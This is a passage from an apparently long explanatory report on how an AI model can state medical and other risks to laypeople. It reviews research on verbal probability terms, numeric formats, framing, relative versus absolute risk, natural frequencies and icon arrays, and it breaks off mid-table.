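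Direction may matter more when people collect several opinions, for example by asking two assistants. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2021) found that people who received two verbal forecasts made more extreme estimates than people who received two numerical ones. Two sources that say "rather likely" can therefore leave someone more confident than either source was. Mislavsky and Gaertig linked this shift to whether the forecasts were above or below 50%. *Combining verbal forecasts* (2022), which re-examines their research, points out that phrases based on "likely" and "unlikely" also differ in direction, so either level or direction could be responsible.

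Readers also agree less about negative words than positive ones. When Wintle and colleagues asked people what certain terms meant in intelligence reports, the standard deviation of the best estimates was about 21 percentage points for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". They suggest that a negative phrase draws attention to an outcome it doesn't name, the event not happening, and that people notice events more than non-events and so get less practice at judging unlikely ones. Some participants may also have confused the chance that the event would happen with the chance that it wouldn't, and answered 80% for "unlikely" when they meant 20%. That would be a problem with the questionnaire, but a user could make the same mistake when reading an answer.

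### Why speakers choose words and listeners want numbers

On average, people prefer to express uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers. Mandel and Irwin call this the "communication mode preference paradox" and cite three studies from between 1988 and 1993 that found it. Speakers prefer words because they are easier and more natural to produce, don't require settling on a figure, and are harder to prove wrong. Listeners prefer numbers because words leave them to guess the figure. Many speakers also believe that their audience cannot cope with numbers. In a study of tweets by the US National Weather Service, 99.9% of the forecasts that expressed a probability did so in words, although forecasters routinely work with numbers.

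The preference varies with the setting, the stakes and habit. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in medicine and intelligence analysis in which speakers tended to prefer numbers, especially when the consequences were serious. In 2004, a Canadian intelligence unit began adding numbers to its probability words, for example "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues report that the analysts resisted at first, because the numbers might look calculated, but grew used to them over the eight-year trial.

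Few of a speaker's reasons for using words instead of numbers apply to an AI assistant. Typing "3 in 100" takes it no more effort than typing "uncommon", and it has no career that a wrong forecast could damage. It may not have a reliable figure, but in that case a confident-sounding word would be unreliable too.

### When the speaker is a machine

Base-rate effects should carry over to assistants almost unchanged, because they come from what the reader already believes about the event. The effects of a phrase's direction should carry over too, because direction is part of the phrase itself. "Quite uncertain" will presumably discourage people from a treatment whether a person or an assistant writes it.

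The politeness effect is harder to predict because it depends on the motives the reader attributes to the speaker. Ulmer and colleagues note that people tend to see language models as human and may intuitively assume they have human motives. A user who finds an assistant kind and encouraging might therefore read "possibly" as a gentle way of breaking bad news, and raise their estimate of the risk. Another might think a machine has no reason to spare anyone's feelings, and take the word literally. A third might assume the company's lawyers wanted the word there, and lower their estimate.

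No one appears to have published a repeat of the deafness study with an assistant in place of the doctor. A simple experiment could give half the participants the message from a doctor and half from an assistant, then ask everyone whether they took "possibly" as doubt, tact or self-protection. When people see the assistant as blunt, the gap between deafness and insomnia should shrink if politeness explains the severity effect, and stay about the same if worry does. Until someone runs such a study, the French figures are a poor guide to how users interpret bad news from an assistant.

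### How organisations came to use fixed scales

In 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. Kent described this in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) and argued for tying each word on a short list to a range of probabilities.

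Such tables are now common. The ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203) contains one with seven steps, and NATO has one with five. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, attached numbers to its likelihood terms in its 2001 assessment. The current scales are inconsistent with one another.

| Term | Directive 203 | NATO | IPCC |
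|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (NATO: highly likely) | 80–95% | over 90% | over 90% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 60–90% | over 66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 10–40% | under 33% |
| Very unlikely (NATO: highly unlikely) | 5–20% | under 10% | under 10% |

A chance of 85% is "very likely" in an American intelligence report but only "likely" in a NATO one. A chance of 57% is "likely" under Directive 203, an "even chance" for NATO, and "more likely than not" for the climate panel. The panel's ranges also overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues point out that readers may assume "likely" stops where "very likely" begins.

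### Do readers use the table?

David Budescu and colleagues tested the climate scale in 2009 by showing people sentences from the panel's reports and asking for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers intended. One group saw only the sentences, a second could consult the table at any time, and a third saw the range next to each term, as in "very likely (90% chance or greater)". As Mandel and Irwin recount, the third group's answers matched the scale best. That group also gave narrower ranges and typical estimates further from 50%.

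In later studies by the same researchers, the table achieved little by itself. In one, the average participant's best estimate fell within the official range 21% of the time without any help, 19% with the table and 30% with the range in the sentence. In another, participants had to click a link to see the table, and they did so only about one time in eight. Replications with samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages, also found that ranges in the text worked better.

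These results could have come from the climate panel's confusing ranges, or from strong opinions about climate change. Wintle and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment with the ranges from Directive 203, which do not overlap. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian, and gave each person eight statements from American intelligence reports. Participants saw the terms alone, with a link to the table, with a range that appeared when they moved the mouse over the term, or with the range in brackets after the term.

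| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range on mouse-over | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only about half the people with the link or the mouse-over range used it even once, although the mouse-over group had explicit instructions. Those who opened the table did so for an average of two of the eight statements. Among people who used these aids, the overlap rose to 44% for the link and 49% for the mouse-over range, still well below the result for brackets. If an assistant keeps its definitions on a help page, most users will probably never read them.

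The figures for overlap need some care. If a reader gives a range from *L_r* to *U_r* and the official range runs from *L_s* to *U_s*, Wintle and colleagues calculate

$$\text{overlap}=100\times\frac{\min(U_r,U_s)-\max(L_r,L_s)}{\max(U_r,U_s)-\min(L_r,L_s)}$$

Someone who thinks "likely" means 60–70% scores only 40% against the official range of 55–80%, even though their range falls entirely within it. Mandel and Irwin criticise the measure for penalising people who are more precise than the scale. When they re-analysed the data with a measure that doesn't do this, agreement was higher in every format, but the comparison between formats came out the same.

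A more basic limit is that someone who has just read "very unlikely (5–20%)" can copy the answer from the brackets when asked what the writer meant. Even so, nearly a fifth of the best estimates in that group fell outside the range, which suggests that some people ignored the definition or didn't accept it. The experiment also doesn't show whether those who gave the right range would have made better decisions because of it.

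### Words, numbers or both

Putting a numeric range in brackets after a word might work because the word and the number support each other, or because the number is enough by itself. Mandel and Irwin tested these explanations in an experiment with 1,202 people in Canada and the United States. Participants saw the NATO table and then read a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians in a humanitarian crisis. The forecast said it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive, or that half would die. Some participants read only the word, some read the word followed by its range, and some read only the range, "60% - 90%" or "10% - 40%".

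The best estimate fell within the NATO range for 69% of participants who read the range, both with and without the word, but for only 40% of those who read the word alone. The word-only group did worse even though they had seen the table moments earlier and could look at it again before answering. Wording the forecast in terms of survival rather than death had no detectable effect.

People who saw only the word gave median answers of about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", so the typical reader did not place either word on the correct side of 50%. More than a third of them answered 49%, 50% or 51%, compared with 9% of those who saw both the word and the range and 6% of those who saw only the range. Such an answer can mean either an even chance or "I don't know". About one in ten of the people who saw only the word gave roughly 50% as their lowest, best and highest estimate, as if they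 could not connect the word with a number. These people were no less numerate than the others.

The scenario probably made this problem worse. The forecast was about half the civilians, which may have made people think of 50%, and those who saw only a word had no other figure to use. The typical reader is unlikely to confuse "likely" with "unlikely" as badly as this experiment suggests. In the study by Wintle and colleagues, people who saw only the words put their best estimate within the official range 59% of the time. The comparison between the combined format and numbers alone is more reliable, since both of those groups saw a range.

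In some studies, adding a word to a number makes matters worse. In the trial described earlier, for example, a label beside a numerical range raised people's estimates of side effects. *Verbal Descriptions Accompanying Numeric Information About the Risk*, a Polish study of small risks of 1 to 10 in 1,000, also found that the wording beside a figure affected people's response to it, but it leaves open whether wording would matter less for a plainly high risk such as 5 in 10. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, participants who read that a side effect was "very common" put the chance at 75% on average, while those who read "very common, 40 out of 100" put it at 54%. The number removed most of the error, but the average was still 14 points too high. Because no group saw "40 out of 100" alone, it is unclear how much of the remaining error was due to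 the word.

The order of word and number also matters. In *Understanding "Unlikely (20% Likelihood)" or "20% Likelihood (Unlikely)" Outcomes*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018) showed people a range of outcomes, such as the distances that lava might flow from a volcano, and asked which distance would fit the forecast. Many people who read "unlikely" chose a distance longer than any shown, as if the word described something that never happens. People who read "unlikely (20% likelihood)" often did the same, even though 20% means one flow in five. When the number came first, as in "20% likelihood (unlikely)", people's choices were closer to those of readers who saw only the number. Readers seem to rely mainly on whichever expression comes first.

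This complicates the advice to put ranges in brackets. The experiments by Budescu's and Wintle's groups placed the word first and asked readers for a probability. Readers could copy it from the brackets and still picture the event as something that won't happen. An assistant that uses both a word and a number should put the number first.

### One scale, a personal scale or no words at all

The case for a common scale is stronger for assistants than it was for intelligence agencies. Many people use more than one assistant, and "likely" should not mean 57% in one and at least 66% in another. A shared definition would also let outsiders check whether events that an assistant calls "likely" happen as often as the definition implies. A common scale could exclude the worst phrases, but only if its designers tested them first. British intelligence officially uses "realistic possibility" for a chance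 of 40–50%. In an online quiz that Kucharski analysed in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, people's answers varied more for that phrase than for any other.

Designers could base the ranges on how ordinary readers already use the words. Wintle and colleagues built such a scale from their participants' answers. It was reasonably close to Directive 203, though participants took "almost no chance" to mean a higher probability than the directive's range and "almost certainly" to mean a lower one. For health questions, the main obstacle is that existing scales have too few steps for small probabilities. The woman's chance of bleeding is 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%. The lowest step in Directive 203 is 1–5%, and the climate panel's "exceptionally unlikely" covers everything under 1%, from 1 in 101 to one in a billion. A scale for medicines would need several more steps below 1%, where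 readers already fail to tell the European labels apart, and Wintle and colleagues warn that people may not be able to distinguish or remember more than seven categories.

An assistant could instead adapt its words to each user. Karelitz and Budescu (2004) studied ways of converting one person's probability words into another's. An assistant could do this by asking a user a few questions and remembering the answers. If "rare" means 10% to the woman with arthritis, the assistant would avoid the word for anything less common. This would address differences between readers, which no common scale can remove. It would not address the effects of base rate, severity and politeness, because the same reader may take "possible" to mean one probability for insomnia and another for deafness. Also, a husband and wife who asked about the same tablet could receive different words for the same risk, and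 each might think the other had received worse news.

Mandel and Irwin would drop words like "likely", at least when the aim is to convey a probability. They add that a range in brackets can also mislead. In "likely (60–90%)", the range defines the word, but a reader could easily take it as the uncertainty about this particular event. An analyst who is confident that the chance is close to 70% would have to print the same range as one who has only a vague idea. Without the word, each analyst could give a range that reflects what they know, such as "65–75%" for the first and "40–90%" for the second.

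Numbers have problems too. Mandel and Irwin acknowledge that "20%" can mean exactly, at least or at most 20%, and Ulmer and colleagues warn that a machine's figure can seem more precise than it is. People with low numeracy may struggle with numbers, but a fixed scale does not serve them better, because in both Wintle's and Mandel's experiments the less numerate participants' interpretations also matched the official ranges less closely.

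If an assistant has a number to give, then, it has little reason to rely on a scale of words for most answers about risk. Answering is harder without a number, because none of these scales has a term for a chance that nobody has measured. If there are no data on patients over 70, the assistant should tell the woman so instead of picking the nearest word.

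## Which kinds of numbers do people understand?

An assistant that gives a number instead of a word still has to choose how to write it. It could tell the woman with arthritis that 5 in 10,000 people bleed in their first year on the tablet, that 0.05% do, that 1 in 2,000 do, or that 99.95% don't. All four describe the same risk, but people find some easier to use and some more alarming.

Most of the evidence comes from health. Making Numbers Meaningful, an American systematic review published as a series of papers in 2025, collects much of it. The review looked for experiments, published up to 2020, that gave patients or other laypeople the same figures in at least two formats, and found 316 articles about probabilities.

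Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025), in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, explain that the reviewers sorted results by which formats a study compared, what readers had to do with the numbers, and what the researchers measured. Reading a single probability, such as the chance of a side effect, is a different task from comparing two, such as the chance of a heart attack with and without a drug. A study that compares percentages, bar charts and grids of symbols on three measures counts as nine findings, because there are three pairs of formats to compare on each measure.

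Two reviewers scored the credibility of each finding from 1 to 10, and a third stepped in when one of them had a conflict of interest. They then graded the evidence for each comparison. A "strong" grade requires consistent results from at least two findings, at least one scoring 7 or more, while a "weak" grade can rest on a single good study. The grades describe how consistent and credible the findings are, not how large the effect is. There can also be strong evidence that a format makes no difference.

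In their review, Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker conclude that no format is best for every purpose. For example, a format that makes a risk seem larger doesn't necessarily help people understand it. The review treats perceived risk and understanding as separate outcomes, so a finding that people perceive a risk as higher in one format than in another doesn't show which format gave them the more accurate impression.

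### Percentages and rates

People seem to judge a risk as equally large whether they read it as a percentage or as a rate with a round denominator, such as "10 in 100". *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) grades the evidence for this as strong. Five of the six findings showed no difference. The sixth compared percentages in a table with rates in running text, so the layout may have caused the difference.

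How well people understand the two formats depends on the task. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks with individual probabilities, and *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks with differences between probabilities. The table gives some of their results.

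| What readers had to do | What worked better | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate with a difference between two risks | Rates such as "5 in 100", rather than percentages or "1 in 20" | Strong |
| Answer questions about a difference | Percentages, rather than rates or both together | Weak |
| Pick the largest or smallest of several risks | Rates, rather than "1 in X" | Weak |
| Pick the most effective treatment | Relative risk reductions, rather than absolute ones | Weak |
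| Work out the absolute reduction | The risks before and after treatment, rather than the relative reduction | Weak |

The result in favour of percentages comes from one large study by Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz, who presented the figures in a drug facts box. People in that study also understood percentages alone better than percentages and rates together, so an assistant that writes "5% (5 in 100)" to suit everyone may make its answer harder to follow. The evidence for rates is stronger, but it covers only calculations, which an assistant can do itself.

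Percentages can be ambiguous when they describe a difference between two risks. If 25% of people have a disease and someone's risk is "5% higher", that person's risk could be 30% (five percentage points more) or 26.25% (a twentieth more). Even Benda and colleagues write "5% higher than average" when they mean 30% compared with 25%. A rate such as "5 more people in every 100" avoids the problem because it has only one meaning.

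Rates are easier to compare when they share a denominator. There is strong evidence that people calculate more accurately when the denominators match, as in "25 in 1,000" and "50 in 1,000", than when they differ, as in "1 in 40" and "1 in 20". An assistant that lists several side effects should use one denominator for all of them. This is awkward when the risks are very different. If 1 in 10 people get a headache from the arthritis tablet and 5 in 10,000 have bleeding, the headache figure becomes 1,000 in 10,000.

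*Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk* (2024), another systematic review, recommends writing every risk as a number in 100, even when it is low. Under that rule, 0.05 in 100 people would bleed on the tablet, which is a twentieth of a person. Larger denominators can avoid such fractions, but in a small study that Ancker and colleagues describe, people remembered rates better with denominators of 100 or 1,000 than with 5,000 or 10,000, mainly because they forgot the larger denominators. The reviewers found too little evidence to say which size is best, but most readers would probably find a fraction of a person harder to understand than a large group of people.

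### Why "1 in X" causes trouble

Writing a risk as "1 in 2,000" is short and familiar, but it tends to make the risk seem larger than the equivalent percentage or rate does. Ancker and colleagues report this effect in 16 of 22 findings and grade the evidence as strong. They found at least moderate evidence of an effect on what people do or intend to do for only three ways of presenting a single probability: the "1 in X" format, anecdotes, and describing outcomes as gains or losses.

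Researchers have not settled why "1 in 10" usually seemed larger than "10 in 100" in these experiments. One idea is that people picture the "1" as a particular person, perhaps themselves. Some studies show a better-known bias, in which people pay more attention to the top number of a fraction than to the bottom one. That bias can't explain the result, because it would make "1 in 10" seem smaller.

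People who read about side effects mostly overestimate small risks, even when they see the exact figure. A format that makes a small risk seem even larger will therefore usually make their estimates less accurate, though it would help if they underestimated the risk.

"1 in X" can also make risks harder to compare, because the smaller risk has the larger number. Someone comparing "1 in 100" with "1 in 250" has to remember that 250 means less likely. Writing them as "10 in 1,000" and "4 in 1,000" makes the order obvious and the difference (6 in 1,000) easy to calculate, whereas few people could work out that 1 in 100 minus 1 in 250 is about 1 in 167.

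Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker state as fact that "1 in X" risks are difficult to compare, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the format affects perceived risk. Ancker and colleagues count two findings in which people picked out the larger risk more easily with rates than with "1 in X", and two in which there was no difference. In one of the two that found no difference, people did better with "1 in X" than with percentages. The evidence still seems strong enough for an assistant to avoid the format, since it loses nothing by writing "5 in 10,000" instead of "1 in 2,000".

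### Gains and losses

Every risk can also be written as the chance of escaping it. "10% of patients get the disease" and "90% of patients stay healthy" contain the same information, but the first usually makes the disease seem more likely. Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence for this effect as moderate for bad outcomes, because four of the eight findings showed no effect. The evidence for good outcomes is strong. In all 11 findings, people thought success was more likely when they read the chance of success rather than the chance of failure.

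The wording can also change which option people prefer. In one well-known problem, people choose between two programmes for 600 patients. With the first, 200 patients will survive. With the second, there is a one-third chance that all 600 will survive and a two-thirds chance that none will. Both programmes save 200 patients on average. People tend to choose the first when the outcomes are described as survivors, but the second when the same outcomes are described as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths.

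An assistant can avoid choosing a frame by giving both sides, as in "5 in 10,000 people bleed, and 9,995 don't", but this adds another number. If there is room for only one, deaths may be easier to compare than survivals. In a trial by Thomas Perneger and Thomas Agoritsas, people were better at choosing the superior drug when they read about deaths than when they read about survival, possibly because 10% and 20% look more different than 90% and 80%. The review grades this result as weak because it rests on a single trial. Reading about deaths may also make people more frightened of both drugs.

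### Absolute and relative risk

Suppose 2 in 1,000 people get a disease each year, and a drug raises the number to 3 in 1,000. The absolute risk has risen by 1 in 1,000, or 0.1 percentage points. The relative risk is 3 divided by 2, or 1.5, so a journalist could truthfully write that the drug makes the disease "50% more likely".

If *p₀* is the risk without the drug and *p₁* is the risk with it, then

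$$\text{absolute increase}=p_1-p_0,\qquad \text{relative increase}=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_0}$$

Dividing by *p₀* removes information about how common the disease was to begin with. The same headline would fit all three diseases in the table.

| Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug | Relative increase | Extra cases per 1,000 people | People taking the drug for each extra case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
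| 2 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 20 in 1,000 | 30 in 1,000 | 50% | 10 | 100 |
| 200 in 1,000 | 300 in 1,000 | 50% | 100 | 10 |

Relative figures strongly influence decisions about treatment. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 findings. In 14 of them, people were more inclined to act when they read that a treatment cut their risk "by half" than when they read only the two absolute risks or the difference between them. The other three showed no significant effect. In some of the 14, people saw the relative figure together with other statistics, so adding the absolute risks doesn't necessarily cancel its influence.

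Someone who knows only that a drug raises a risk by 50% can't tell whether it causes 1 extra case or 100 extra cases per 1,000 people. They also need to know the starting risk. But people who see only small absolute numbers may undervalue a useful treatment, so greater willingness to accept a treatment after seeing its relative effect isn't proof of a misunderstanding.

Some readers may have a fair idea of that starting risk. But even if the average guess of a large group is correct, individual guesses can be far too high or too low, as happens with probability words, so the average doesn't show whether a relative figure is enough. An experiment on news stories or chatbots therefore needs to report how many readers came close to the true figure.

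Weak evidence suggests that people choose the most effective of several treatments more easily when they see relative risk reductions. Comparing relative reductions makes sense if all the treatments are for the same disease, because the starting risk is the same and the largest relative reduction is also the largest absolute one. The method fails across diseases with different starting risks. Halving a risk of 2 in 1,000 prevents one case per 1,000 people, while cutting a risk of 100 in 1,000 by a tenth prevents ten.

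The way an assistant presents an absolute difference also matters. People worried less about side effects when they read the starting risk and the increase ("3 more people in 100, on top of 10 in 100") than when they read both totals ("13 in 100, compared with 10 in 100"). Benda and colleagues grade this evidence as moderate. For the arthritis tablet, suppose 2 in 10,000 similar people would bleed in a year without it. The tablet then accounts for 3 of the 5 bleeds. An assistant could truthfully tell the woman that the tablet makes bleeding two and a half times as likely, but she would learn more from "3 more people in every 10,000" about the risk she would be accepting in return for less pain.

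Doctors sometimes express the difference as a number needed to treat, which is the number of people who have to take a treatment for one of them to benefit:

$$\text{number needed to treat}=\frac{1}{|p_1-p_0|}$$

If a treatment lowers the risk of death from 10% to 5%, the number needed to treat is 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20. This has the same drawback as "1 in X", since a larger number means a smaller benefit. It also leaves out the starting risk, because a fall from 90% to 85% gives the same 20. There is strong evidence that people are less inclined to take a treatment when its benefit is presented this way than in most other formats. That might only mean that the format makes benefits look small, but Benda and colleagues also report a study in which people gave fewer correct answers when they received the number needed to treat, even when they had other figures. An assistant has little reason to use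 it with a layperson.

### What does a positive test mean?

People find medical test results especially hard to interpret because doing so requires combining three numbers. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and a test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't. If someone tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

Many people answer 90%, confusing the chance that an ill person tests positive with the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. The correct calculation uses Bayes' rule, which divides the share of people who are ill and test positive by the share who test positive at all:

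$$P(\text{ill}\mid\text{positive})=\frac{0.01\times0.90}{0.01\times0.90+0.99\times0.09}\approx0.092$$

The problem is easier in natural frequencies, which are counts of people from one imagined group. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill, and 9 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 89 also test positive. So 9 of the 98 people who test positive are ill, or about 9%. The multiplication is already done, so the reader only has to add 9 and 89 and compare 9 with the total.

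Whole numbers alone don't have this effect. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* distinguishes the format of the numbers in a problem from how the people in it are sampled. The test result would still be hard to interpret if an assistant wrote that 90 of 100 ill people and 9 of 100 healthy people test positive. A reader who added the positives together would conclude that 90 of the 99 people who test positive are ill, or 91%, which is ten times too high. The counts have to come from a single group with the same ratio of healthy to ill people as in real life.

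Some papers use "natural frequencies" for any statement such as "5 in 100", but Making Numbers Meaningful reserves the term for linked counts like those in the example, and argues that this clears up some apparent contradictions in the literature. Evidence that linked counts help people interpret tests doesn't show that "5 in 100" is better than "5%" for a single side effect.

Natural frequencies can greatly improve people's answers to the test problem. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students solved four problems, with either probabilities or natural frequencies. On average, 7% of answers were correct with probabilities and 45% with natural frequencies. On the problem where the change of format helped most, the share rose from 1% to 59%. Even with natural frequencies, the medical students got most answers wrong across the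 four problems.

The benefit of frequencies over probabilities varies widely between experiments. *Evidencing How Experience and Problem Format Affect Probabilistic Reasoning Through Interaction Analysis* reports two studies. In the first, where participants' earlier experience matched the numbers in the problem, 39% answered correctly when the problem used frequencies and 14% when it used probabilities. In the second, where their experience didn't match, the figures fell to 9% and 2%. If this applies outside the laboratory, someone whose relatives have all had accurate test results may find it hard to accept even a clear explanation of false alarms.

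Sometimes natural frequencies make no difference. *Do Different Mental Models Influence Cybersecurity Behavior?* describes an experiment that used an internet security problem in which 2 of 100 cases tested positive and one of those two was genuine. The correct answer was one half, and about 14.5% of participants gave it in either format. The wording of the question may partly explain this result. The researchers asked "what is the likelihood" in such general terms that some people answered "very likely", which was marked as wrong. A question in the form "how many out of how many?" fits natural frequencies better. Readers also need wording that makes clear which group each number counts.

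An assistant can give the answer first ("of every 98 people who test positive, about 9 are ill") and then show where the numbers come from, so the user doesn't have to work it out. It must base the figures on the right group of people. If the user already has symptoms, and 100 in 1,000 people with those symptoms have the disease, then 90 ill people and 81 healthy ones will test positive. The chance that someone who tests positive is ill rises from 9% to 53%, although the test is the same. An assistant that doesn't know which group the user belongs to should ask before it gives a figure.

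### Who, and over how long?

A risk figure is incomplete unless it specifies the group of people and the period of time it covers. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write materials to help patients decide, criticises "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't specify whose chance it is. It prefers "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes".

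The period can change the number a great deal. If the yearly chance of an event is *p* and stays the same, the chance that it happens at least once in *t* years is

$$1-(1-p)^t$$

For a yearly chance of 5 in 10,000, the formula gives about 50 in 10,000 over ten years. Whether it suits a drug depends on when the harm occurs. If most patients who bleed on the arthritis tablet do so in the first few weeks, the ten-year risk will be much lower than this estimate.

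There is too little research to say which time period people understand best. Ancker and colleagues describe one good finding, that people thought a risk was much higher when they saw it over a lifetime than over ten years. But the lifetime number was higher, so readers were right to think so. An assistant should use the period that matches the decision, such as one year for someone who will take a tablet for a year. Comparing the tablet's one-year risk with the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash would make the tablet look safer than it is.

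### Comparisons with familiar risks

A number such as "5 in 10,000" may mean little to someone who has never had to think about such small chances. In an article summarised in Alzheimer Europe's *Using numerical comparisons to help patients make choices* (2026), Ellen Peters and Nadine Jennings suggest comparing a medical number with one patients can relate to. They argue that this helps patients interpret abstract figures and guides their sense of risk.

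The experiments in the Making Numbers Meaningful review offer only limited support for comparing one risk with another. There is moderate evidence that mentioning the chance of another event, such as a car accident, doesn't change how large or worrying a risk seems. But comparisons can reduce the effect of the order in which people read information. In a study by Peter Ubel and colleagues, people were more concerned about a drug's side effects when they read about its benefits before its harms than when they read about the harms first. This difference disappeared when they also saw the chances of other events.

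Comparing a reader's risk with the average person's can influence them in unhelpful ways. In one experiment that Benda and colleagues describe, people considered a drug's benefit more important when told that their risk was above average than when told it was below average, even though the risk itself was the same. The average doesn't change how much good the drug would do. However, 15 findings on how an average affects perceived risk or worry were inconsistent. An average may still be useful to someone who wants to know whether their result is unusual.

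### Ranges and false precision

The figure of 5 in 10,000 for the arthritis tablet is based on only three bleeds, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 15 in 10,000. Readers can't see this uncertainty if an assistant gives only the single figure, but a range alone takes them more effort to understand.

Ancker and colleagues found weak evidence, from three findings, that people answer questions about a probability more easily when they see a single figure than a range. But in the most credible finding, the group shown the range had to report its highest value, which is slightly harder than repeating a single number. A range increased perceived risk or worry in 5 of 12 findings and made no difference in the other 7. Adding a sentence such as "we cannot predict the future of any one person" seems to change neither. Ranges can also affect whether people trust the source, which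 is separate from how well they understand the number.

Readers may not know what kind of range they are seeing. "1 to 15 in 10,000" could mean that a single rate is uncertain, or that the risk is 1 in 10,000 for some patients and 15 in 10,000 for others. The European leaflets use a third kind, in which "up to 1 in 100" gives only the upper limit of a category. In studies that compared such categories with exact rates, people identified and calculated risks more accurately with the exact rates. An assistant that gives a range should therefore explain it: "Our best estimate is 5 in 10,000. The trial was too small to be sure, and the true figure could be as low as 1 or as high as 15."

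Extra decimal places cause the opposite problem, because they imply more precision than the data support. If one more patient in the trial had bled, the estimated risk would have risen by a third, from 5 to 6.7 in 10,000, so reporting it as "0.050%" would be misleading.

Needless digits also make numbers harder to remember. In a large study by Holly Witteman and colleagues, people recalled their chance of cancer best when it was a whole number, and recall got worse with each decimal place up to three. Ancker and colleagues also describe a finding that people perceived a risk as higher when it had more digits, though the increase wasn't steady. The evidence for each result is graded weak because it comes from a single finding. But rounding loses no information when the data can't support the extra digits.

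### Readers with low numeracy

The review does not directly show which of these formats work best for people who struggle with numbers. Benda and colleagues did not analyse the results by numeracy because too few comparable studies had divided their participants in the same way. A format that helps the average participant may mainly help those who are already good with numbers.

More people solved the problem with natural frequencies than with probabilities, but those who succeeded still tended to be more numerate. In the two studies with matching and mismatching experience, the median numeracy score with frequencies was 4.19 for people who answered correctly and 3.88 for those who didn't. With probabilities, the medians were 4.17 and 3.89. This suggests that a better format won't remove the advantage of being good with numbers. The comparison doesn't rule out that frequencies helped less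 numerate people, because it shows only who answered correctly in each condition.

The safest approach is to leave readers less to calculate. According to the review, guidelines for inclusive communication advise writers to do the arithmetic themselves, because the effort and skill it requires can keep some people from understanding the numbers. For adults who struggle with tasks that take several steps, "5 in 10,000" is probably easier than "0.05%", and "3 more people in every 10,000" is easier than two rates that they have to subtract. A relative risk alone or a number needed to treat would be a poor choice, because both require further steps to work out the chance itself.

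When an answer contains several risks, a small table may also help. Ancker and colleagues found weak evidence that people can find a particular probability more easily in a table than in running text. An assistant could list each side effect on its own line, use the same denominator and time period for all of them, and put the most serious one first.

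## When do icon arrays and other pictures help?

An icon array is a grid of symbols in which each symbol stands for one person and a different colour or shape marks the people who come to harm. This one shows a risk of 3 in 100:

```
● ● ● ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
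○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
```

Someone who reads "3 in 100" can think about the three and forget the hundred, a habit psychologists call denominator neglect. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* (Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely, 2012) describes an experiment in which people rated a cancer as riskier when it killed "1,286 out of 10,000" people than when it killed "24.14 out of 100", although the second rate is almost twice as high. In an icon array of the same 3-in-100 risk, the 97 people who escape harm fill most of the picture, so they are harder to overlook.

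### Readers with low numeracy

*Using Icon Arrays to Communicate Medical Risks* (Galesic, Garcia-Retamero and Gigerenzer, 2009) tested arrays in Berlin on 59 people aged 62 to 77 and 112 university students. Everyone read about three ways to lower a medical risk, such as taking aspirin to prevent a stroke or heart attack. Half read only the relative reduction ("13%"), and half read the absolute risks (8% without aspirin and 7% with it). A random half also saw two arrays of 1,000 circles, one for people who took the treatment and one for people who didn't. Everyone then estimated how many of 1,000 people would fall ill with and without the treatment.

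More people worked out the size of the reduction when they had the arrays, and the gain was largest for those in the less numerate half of their age group. But switching from relative to absolute risks mattered more, accounting for about 20% of the variation in accuracy, compared with about 6% for the arrays.

Garcia-Retamero and Galesic then ran a larger study, summarised by Garcia-Retamero and colleagues, with national samples of 513 Americans and 534 Germans. Participants read about an invented drug that halved the risk of dying from a heart attack. In one version, 80 of 800 patients died without the drug and 5 of 100 died with it. Anyone who compares only the deaths, 80 and 5, will think the drug does far more than halve the risk. Other versions used groups of equal size. The table shows how many people misjudged the reduction.

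| What participants saw | Wrong, lower numeracy | Wrong, higher numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of different sizes, numbers only | 74% | 26% |
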